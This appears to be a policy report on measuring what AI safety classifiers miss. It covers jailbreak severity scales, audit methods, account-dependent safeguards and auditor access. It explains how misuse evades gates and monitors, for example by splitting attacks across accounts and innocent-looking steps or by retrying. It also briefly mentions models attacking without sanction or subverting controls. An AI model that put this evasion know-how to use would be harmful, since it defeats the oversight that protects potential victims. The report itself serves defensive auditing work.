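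- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of an expert, or help that makes experts much faster.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

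The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain. If a model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak's level drops to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

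This moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one jailbreak adds, but it can hide a large increase in risk that happens in small steps. Suppose the best available model succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time, and five developers then release new models in turn, each ten percentage points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a gain of only ten points, but an attacker's chance of success has risen from 10% to 60%.

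The baseline also depends on which models an attacker can use. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have cyber safeguards too, and Anthropic didn't say whether these were on when it repeated Amazon's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four leading models. The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, covering weapons and cyber threats, for the two models with the weakest safeguards, but none for the two with the strongest. Attackers can therefore get a capability fairly easily if a model with the weaker safeguards has it, but not if only models with the stronger safeguards do.

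Adding the scores together causes a different problem. Suppose two jailbreaks are scored in the order of the list above. One gives attackers a little help but is broad, easy to use and well known, so it scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. The other gets expert-level work from the model but is narrower, harder to use and almost unknown, so it scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. Many people would worry more about the second, although its total is lower.

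Adding points makes sense if each extra point, on any axis, multiplies a jailbreak's danger by the same factor. If that factor is three, the first jailbreak, which scores two points higher than the second, is nine times as dangerous. But this assumes that a point for discoverability raises the danger as much as a point for capability gain, and Anthropic offers no evidence that it does. Discoverability can also change overnight if someone publishes the technique, so each score should include the date it was assigned.

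Software security has had similar trouble with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. The CJS scale has the same gap, because a jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

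The most serious weakness is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. If a developer scores the capability gain as zero, the jailbreak is classed as informational, whatever the other three scores would have been. The developer can influence that score by choosing which models to compare, which tasks to use and how many attempts to allow. On Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 or close to it, and Anthropic published the scale just after the government had suspended its model over that finding. Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be run by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Resilient Cyber's author also has an interest, as a founding member of an OWASP project that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

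### The industry version

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework's four factors are nearly the same as Anthropic's, but each is scored from 0 to 3.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. It still adds the scores, but capability gain now limits how low or high the final rating can be. This should fix the problem with the two invented jailbreaks, since a technique that offers little new capability can no longer get a high rating just by being popular and easy to use. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero means ordinary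 policies and security ratings should deal with the problem, not that the problem is harmless.

The baseline still shifts as available models improve. The Forum also gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that makes a guarded model about as capable as an unguarded one. That is a large gain for a model like Fable 5, but full access to a model no better than its free competitors adds nothing, so the comparison with available tools has to come first.

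The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. The scale is a common standard, but the companies whose models it rates still control it. Independent measurements of the baseline would make their ratings easier to check. The security firm Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December that compares leading models on 17 benchmarks, including some for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The firm says it pays for these tests itself and publishes the underlying results. It also does paid work for AI developers and ran the bug bounty on Fable 5's safeguards, so it isn't wholly independent of them.

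### What Fable 5.1 allows

Anthropic moved the boundary again with Fable 5.1, which it has allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Its October list of permitted uses for its generally available models, quoted by Help Net Security, includes code review, patching known problems, sorting security alerts and "vulnerability finding in owned source code". *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) still describes Fable 5.1's safeguards as conservative and says they block most cyber work.

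In July, the criterion was whether other models could find the same flaw. The October wording refers instead to who owns the code. A classifier can't reliably check that either, since a user can paste in someone else's program and claim to have written it.

When a developer permits a use, the gate stops blocking it, so *m* becomes 1 in the formula for that use and everyone gets the strong model's full advantage. Anthropic's June tests give a rough idea of how large this could be. In one test, Mythos 5 found a way to crash 80.0% of the programs through a memory flaw, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.1 has a similar advantage, allowing it to search for flaws adds 18.5 percentage points to any user's chance of finding one. A 5% miss rate on Firefox exploits adds only 4.0 points, although a working exploit is more dangerous than a crash. A count of misses would not include the 18.5-point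 increase, because the policy no longer forbids the search.

That may still be worthwhile, because defenders get the same help as attackers. Partners using the Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. But a falling miss rate after such a change doesn't mean attackers are getting less help from the model.

The policy now also depends more on who is asking. In July, Anthropic said it would block high-risk uses until it could limit them to people it trusted. The program it expanded on 6 October does this in three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, the second adds authorised penetration testing, and the third is for a small group of organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. If a classifier allows a request to attack a test network, that is a miss when the request comes from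 an ordinary account but not when it comes from a verified red team. An auditor therefore has to record each test account's tier to tell whether an allowed request is a miss.

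## Where do moderation and fraud methods fail for capability-based routing?

The methods that outsiders use on social networks, banks and government programmes all assume something about the system under test. Capability-based routing breaks many of those assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | Does capability-based routing meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Archive audit, as with Facebook's political ads | Outsiders can see what passed | No. Conversations are private |
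| Seeded test, as with planted names in sanctions screening | The auditor can write realistic cases, and testing doesn't change the system's behaviour | Partly. Realistic cases can be dangerous or illegal, and some gates react to repeated testing |
| Paired test suite, as in HateCheck | A small change of wording changes the right verdict in a known way | Partly. The right verdict can also depend on who asks and what other models can do |
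| Below-the-line sampling, as in money-laundering monitors | Most misses score just under the threshold, and reviewers recognise them | Partly. Well-disguised requests score low, and reviewers need specialist knowledge |
| Covert account, as in GAO's insurance applications | The system treats the tester as it would treat a real offender | Often not. Some checks depend on the account's history and status |
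| Outcome tracking, as with disputed card payments | Someone eventually reports most failures | No. The user is satisfied, and the victim rarely knows that a model was involved |

### Private conversations

The Facebook audit could count misses because ads are public. Most conversations with AI models are private, and a public archive of them would expose medical questions, trade secrets and other sensitive information. The few public collections are too small to contain many dangerous requests.

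The best substitute is for the auditor to write a second detector and have the developer run it over the logs. Specialists then read only the exchanges that the detector flagged and the gate passed. This exposes fewer private conversations than reading a random sample, but it still exposes some, and it can't find misses that the second detector also overlooks.

Some traffic leaves no logs to sample. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that verified security organisations can use Claude Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, and that the model is compatible with Zero Data Retention, under which the developer doesn't keep the customer's conversations. Auditors may therefore be unable to sample conversations from some of the customers with the fewest restrictions.

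### Misuse without a complaint

Cardholders can spot a fraudulent payment on their statement and call the phone number printed next to it. If a gate lets through a request for help with a cyberattack, the victim may notice the attack months later and find malware or a stolen password, but probably won't find out which model helped. An auditor who relied on outcomes to find misses involving biological weapons would have to wait for a disaster.

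*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations worldwide, through tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, which no outsider could have done.

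Investigators can still work backwards from known attacks. If victims, police and security firms share details of an attack, the developer can search its logs for matching conversations. A few dozen traced attacks would reveal a lot about what kinds of requests get through. They wouldn't give a miss rate, because attackers who get caught are not a random sample of all attackers. The developer would also have to keep conversations for a long time, which would reduce users' privacy.

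Payment companies also learn from the suspicious payments they deliberately let through. No developer should release answers it suspects of helping with a weapon. It could instead let the fallback model answer the user, generate the strong model's answer in private and ask specialists to grade it. That would show how many reroutes were necessary without giving users dangerous answers. However, this method covers only the requests the classifier flagged, and it leaves the developer with a collection of dangerous answers to guard.

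### Judging whether an answer is dangerous

A trained native speaker can usually tell whether a tweet is hateful by reading it. To judge an answer about virology, a reviewer has to decide whether the policy covers the question, whether the answer is correct and whether it would save a capable person any work. A fluent answer may contain an error that makes it useless. The reviewer also needs to compare the answer with weaker models' answers to the same question, because a miss does little harm if it adds no capability beyond what those models provide.

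Government testers have had the best tools for this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave them versions of its models without safeguards, which helped them score harmful answers precisely. Testers who have versions with and without safeguards can also check whether a jailbreak has made the answer worse.

Expert grading takes a lot of time. Suppose an auditor has 300 requests and wants three experts to each grade the answers from the guarded system, the fallback model and the best outside alternative. At 20 minutes an answer, that takes 900 hours. The auditor could instead grade only the answers to requests that got past the gate, which would take 45 hours if 15 did.

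Even 45 hours may be hard to arrange, because few people have the right knowledge. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score on a single biology test of its newest model should cause concern, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts can instead write a marking scheme once and let a model apply it, but they then have to check a sample of the model's grades.

### Dangerous test material and harmless stand-ins

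Global Witness wrote hateful ads and withdrew them before anyone saw them, so its tests did little harm. But a realistic request about a pathogen may itself contain information that few people have, and if it gets past the classifier, the auditor also receives the dangerous answer. An audit that finds many misses therefore produces a collection of dangerous information that someone might want to steal.

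OpenAI tests its biology safeguards against three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It has shown the scenarios to selected third parties but doesn't publish them, because the details could help an attacker. In August, when it first warned about Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI also promised to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for riskier evaluations.

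Some tests are illegal if they succeed. In the UK, for example, creating child sexual abuse images is a crime, so a tester who got an image generator to produce one would have committed an offence. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported on an amendment that would let "authorised testers" check whether models can produce such images before release. Ministers would choose the testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) noted in July that only some of its provisions were in force.

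Harmless stand-ins avoid these problems, but the gate may treat them differently from harmful requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives programmers a test string that always produces a refusal. The string is useful for checking that an app handles refusals properly, but it can't reveal what the classifier misses. If the gate lets through a question about a harmless bacterium, that may be the correct decision rather than a miss.

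Brown and colleagues could use hacking puzzles from public benchmarks as stand-ins for real attacks because they ran their own monitor and wrote its policy, which banned the puzzles. They add that they aren't claiming such puzzles should be refused. An outsider can't rewrite a live gate's policy, so the gate may be correct to allow a puzzle.

Artificial test cases can let two organisations test a classifier together when neither can share its sensitive data. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) used them to test Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier, since the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the company generated hundreds of cases from the agency's example prompts. The agency then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly,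 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, which puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and was right on 96.2% of all prompts. Misses were therefore 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then have contained about 80 harmless prompts. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 4%, which would be too high for live traffic.

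The 94.8% may also be too high. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the agency's material both to train the classifier and to test it. If the test prompts resembled the training prompts, the classifier would probably do worse on requests that real users wrote. Anthropic has since run the classifier on live traffic. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggests the classifier "works well with real Claude conversations", but that passage gives no miss rate for those conversations.

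A secure laboratory could make stand-ins more useful by comparing how often the gate catches them with how often it catches real requests. Suppose it submits 100 of each, and the gate catches 95 real requests and 70 stand-ins. Other auditors would then know that a 70% catch rate on the stand-ins is normal and a fall to 50% deserves investigation. The laboratory would need vetted staff and would have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer retrained the classifier. Everyone else would have to trust its count, because it couldn't publish the real requests.

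### Rare severe cases

A test might contain 980 routine forbidden requests and 20 that would help someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands. If the classifier misses ten of each, its overall miss rate is 2%, but it misses half of the weapon requests.

An average miss rate can mislead when a classifier restricts access to a dangerous capability, because a handful of misses can account for nearly all the risk. It is less misleading for card fraud, where a card's limit caps most losses, and for hateful posts, where one more miss usually adds a little more harm.

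The remedy is to report a separate rate for each severity level. OpenAI does this for the biology refusals trained into Astra itself, a separate layer from the classifiers. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Estimating separate rates takes more test cases. If a gate catches all 20 severe requests in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such requests is still 14%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 60 requests without a miss. Severe requests are also the hardest to write and the most dangerous to store.

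An average over attempts can mislead in the same way as an average over requests. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This better measures what a persistent attacker can do, but it doesn't measure risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming in general can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

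### Harm that takes many steps

A moderation audit can treat each post as a separate case, but serious misuse of an AI model usually takes many requests. OpenAI is less worried about a single biology answer getting past one layer of defence because it expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help, and it assesses cyber risk "at the operation and campaign level".

Suppose a task has ten steps that the gate should stop, and the gate misses each one 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten steps pass is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if 30% of evasion techniques work, and a technique that works on one step works on all of them, someone who picks a technique at random completes the task 30% of the time. A test of single requests would show a 30% miss rate in both cases, although the risk differs by a factor of about 50,000.

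Persistence matters almost as much. If misses are independent but the attacker can retry each step, the odds change quickly:

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% |

Long tasks protect against misuse only if the gate's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other and something, such as an account ban, stops people from trying again.

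An auditor can test for a shared weakness by attempting whole tasks. If 30% of techniques evade the classifier at every step, ten runs with ten different techniques have a 97% chance of at least one complete success. If the classifier instead misses each step independently 30% of the time, and each step gets one try, that chance is about 0.006% for a ten-step task. Each run needs someone who can follow the whole task and judge whether the result would work.

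Sometimes misuse succeeds even though the gate judges each request correctly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which any applicant might want. An audit of individual requests would find no misses, even if every such scheme succeeded. *Magnet* (2026) argues that developers should track what each user has gradually enabled a model to produce, instead of looking for harmful intent in one conversation at a time.

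Attacks are harder to catch if the attacker spreads the work over several accounts. Brown and colleagues found that a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught such attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They built a second monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the second monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same false alarm rate.

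This is a real improvement, but the test was easier than live traffic in several ways. The monitor wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, about 30 times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's full system would have refused in its trial on live traffic. Harmful conversations were about 1,000 times as common as in the earlier gate example, which had a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Brown and colleagues say the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. They also counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, although a real attacker might carry on after a block.

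The timing of a monitor's flag also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In a simulated conversation from the paper, an AI agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would come before there was anything harmful to detect, and one at message 71 would be too late.

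Across 17 set-ups, Pramod and colleagues' best monitors were good at ranking harmful conversations above harmless ones. For tasks split into innocent-looking parts, a harmful conversation outscored a harmless one about 95% of the time. But on those tasks every monitor was poor at flagging the harm within the right period. An audit that checks only whether a conversation was ever flagged would miss this weakness. They also warn that benchmark results probably overestimate real safety, because attackers can invent methods the benchmark doesn't include.

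The best audit of long tasks uses complete tasks, spread over several sessions and accounts, and records when each flag came and what the user had already obtained. Such an audit is slow and expensive. In the red-teaming of Brown and colleagues' monitor, six people worked over two months and used 1,159 user identities.

### Safeguards that depend on the account

GAO's fictitious applicants were useful because the insurance marketplace had no reason to treat them differently from real ones. But AI developers increasingly adjust their safeguards to the account. Anthropic says it is refining its Opus classifiers partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring systems take in more context for those accounts.

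Safeguards are looser for verified users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the same request, for code that demonstrates a published software flaw, sent from two accounts. The system flags or refuses it on an ordinary account but answers it on one that OpenAI has approved for defensive work. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such code under its default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders.

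If a gate treats accounts differently, an auditor can measure the wrong miss rate even if the test is sound. Suppose the gate misses 20% of forbidden requests from new accounts and 5% from accounts marked as suspicious. An auditor sends 300 forbidden requests from one new account, and the developer marks it as suspicious after the first 50. On average, 10 of the first 50 requests and 12.5 of the remaining 250 get through, so the audit finds a miss rate of 7.5%. An attacker who kept switching to new accounts would get 20% through. If the developer had instead approved the auditor's account for security research, the measured rate could be far higher than the rate for ordinary users.

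Sending one request from each account avoids this. To detect a difference between 20% and 5%, the auditor needs about 60 requests from each type of account, which means opening about 60 new accounts. This takes money and phone numbers and may break the developer's terms. New accounts also lack the months of ordinary use that might make an attacker's stolen account look trustworthy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) addresses a similar gap by having experts adjust the red team's results for illegal strategies that the team can't use.

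Testing from 60 new accounts may not give 60 independent results if the monitor compares the accounts with each other. Brown and colleagues' monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, so an auditor's earlier requests would make later ones more likely to be flagged. An early version of that monitor also kept ambiguous examples in memory too long, which caused many false alarms, so a large audit of a similar live system might get real users blocked.

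The developer can solve both problems by giving the auditor a separate copy of the monitor and a way to reset its memory, as Brown and colleagues did for their red team. It can also provide test accounts, each with a fixed level of trust, so the auditor can run the same requests at each level. But the developer then knows which accounts are tests, so the auditor can also open a few covert accounts and compare the results with those from the official accounts. If the covert accounts get noticeably more dangerous answers, the official results are too favourable.

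### What carries over

False alarm tests need almost no change for capability-based routing. The test cases are harmless, so anyone can write, send and publish them, and a failure is easy to recognise. HateCheck's method of pairing similar cases with opposite verdicts also works, as long as the policy clearly separates the cases in each pair. An auditor can publish the harmless case and keep the dangerous one private.

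Seeded tests remain the best way for outsiders to look for misses, because they don't depend on public traffic or victims' complaints. They are easier to run on Anthropic's API than on a social network because the API returns refusal categories. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models that return these categories, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, so an auditor can run the same requests on all six and compare the verdicts.

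GAO's practice of recording every step also applies here. If an auditor notes the account, the time, the verdict and the model that answered, the developer can match a failure to its own records and find out whether the classifier missed the request or the system failed to act on a flag.

Comparisons over time are more reliable than any single miss rate. Suppose an auditor sends the same 100 private requests before and after an update, from the same kinds of account, and the number that pass rises from 2 to 12. The increase is good evidence that the gate has become weaker on requests like these, because any bias in the choice of requests is the same both times. That bias does mean that neither figure can be taken as the miss rate on live traffic.

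## What access does an outside auditor need, and who can grant it?

Anyone with an account can test a safeguard by sending it the same private set of requests before and after an update. But only the developer can grant the access needed to find out why some requests got through or how well the safeguard performs on real traffic.

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor writes 200 requests that the developer's published policy seems to forbid. The table shows what the auditor learns as the developer grants more access, with ranges at 95% confidence.

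| Access added | What the auditor finds | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Six of the first 40 requests get an answer, then the developer bans the account | The gate fails on about 6% to 30% of such requests |
| Research account exempt from bans | 30 of all 200 requests get an answer | The gate fails on about 10% to 21% of them, at least for this account |
| Classifier decisions and scores | The classifier flagged 12 of the 30, but the system answered anyway | The classifier passed 18, and the system failed to act on 12 |
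| Full written policy | The policy allows 20 of the 200 requests, including five of the 18 | The classifier missed 13 of 180 forbidden requests, or 7% |
| Model with the classifier switched off | The model itself refuses 100 of the 155 forbidden requests that the full system stopped | Only the classifier stands in the way of the other 55 |
| Sampled logs, with users' privacy protected | Most harmful requests in the logs are parts of long conversations, unlike the test requests | The 7% is a poor guide to live traffic |
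| Retest after every change | After an update, 40 of the 180 forbidden requests get an answer, up from 25 | The gate has become weaker, and the earlier result is out of date |

### What each kind of access adds

The first two rows are black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. But a gate that treats accounts differently may be looser with an attacker than with the auditor, so black-box results for such a gate are not guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice, contrary to the paper's claim.

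In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that black-box auditors can't study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. In the example, these auditors would know that 30 requests got through but not that 12 of them need a fix outside the classifier. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

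Exempting the research account from bans allows a larger test but removes a safeguard. A real attacker would have lost the account after 40 requests. The auditor should ask the developer to record when it would have banned the research account, and should report that alongside the failure rate.

Scores show how far below the threshold each missed request fell. If ten of the 18 requests the classifier let through scored just under the threshold, lowering it would catch them but also cause more false alarms. Catching the other eight would require a better classifier. The developer gives up little by sharing the written policy, and without it the auditor would count five answers the classifier was right to allow as misses.

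Casper and colleagues want auditors to go further and get white-box access, which includes a system's weights and internal activations. This allows much stronger automated attacks. A safeguard that withstands them will probably also withstand attackers without white-box access, though ordinary users may be unable to carry out an attack found this way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and can turn its safety classifiers on and off. At the second, they spend months, interview staff, read internal safety documents and repeat some of the company's own tests. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level and $1 million or more for the second. The third and fourth levels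 involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the third level looked very difficult to achieve and the fourth looked infeasible.

First-level auditors accept most of the developer's statements without checking them. If the developer gave them a system with stricter safeguards than its customers get, by mistake or on purpose, they might never notice. Second-level auditors check that the system they are testing is the one the developer has deployed.

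Even the second level may not be enough to estimate recall. Brundage and colleagues list samples of training and testing logs as typical access at this level, but not customers' conversations. One way to protect users is to have an AI model summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Another is to run the analysis inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps each party's data hidden from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with PySyft software, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

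Auditors need to retest because of what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. A developer can relax a filter's threshold, swap in a different classifier or change the routing for some users without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when one stops being true. For a gate, the assumptions would include the classifier's version, the threshold and the routing rules. Auditors would need the developer to tell them whenever any of these changed, or they would have to keep sending test requests to find out.

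### Bug bounties and government testers

A bug bounty can attract many testers, but it usually gives them little access beyond the product itself. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic reviews the submissions itself. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

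In bounties like these, the developer pays, decides which findings qualify and sets the terms for publishing them. This works well for finding jailbreaks that the developer wants to fix, but does little to measure the miss rate. Participants earn nothing for sending 300 plainly worded requests and reporting that the safeguard missed three.

Government institutes get much more access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off developers' classifiers as a trusted testing partner. Its work is publicly funded but depends on agreements with the companies. AISI says the UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it added a collaboration with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing.

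In the US, CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the agency would use in its evaluations, and that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models. Anthropic has promised its government partners early access, technical staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. It has also promised to let them test any new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak.

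These promises cover most of the items in the table, but not the logs. They also make the testers depend on staff time and computing power from the company being tested. AISI publishes some of its own evaluations, such as one in September on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, but the companies published its safeguard results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in their system cards. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

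### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge, promising "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By mid-November both companies had begun, on quite different terms.

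Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

METR will publish its own risk assessments. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, says that Anthropic can't veto them but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as sensitive customer data. METR may tell readers that it has removed something, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

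Elbadil describes a three-tier system for evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This matters for biology safeguards because SecureBio has the specialist knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous but less freedom to report what it finds.

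Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but it could lose other income from Anthropic if its report is critical.

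OpenAI's programme began a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them.
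- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

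Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI keeps considerable control over access. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

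Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on publication. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That last right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or wasn't able to check.

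Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

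Employees also have to feel free to talk to auditors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

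The larger problem in finding out what a classifier gate misses is the choice of what to audit. OpenAI's first assignments concern how models behave during training and inside the company. As OpenAI describes them, none involves counting the dangerous customer requests that its biology and cyber classifiers let through. METR's broader access at Anthropic might allow such a count, but METR would have to choose to do one.

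Embedded evaluators could find failures that no test of the public product would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractor chats for eleven months, and an evaluator with a list of deployments and access to their settings could have found this in an afternoon.

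### Keeping auditors independent

Nonprofits that use their own money are freer to criticise, but they are few and need funding. Companies can pay for far more work, but the auditor then depends on its client. Brundage and colleagues cite the financial auditing failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly firm. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for third-level audits. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

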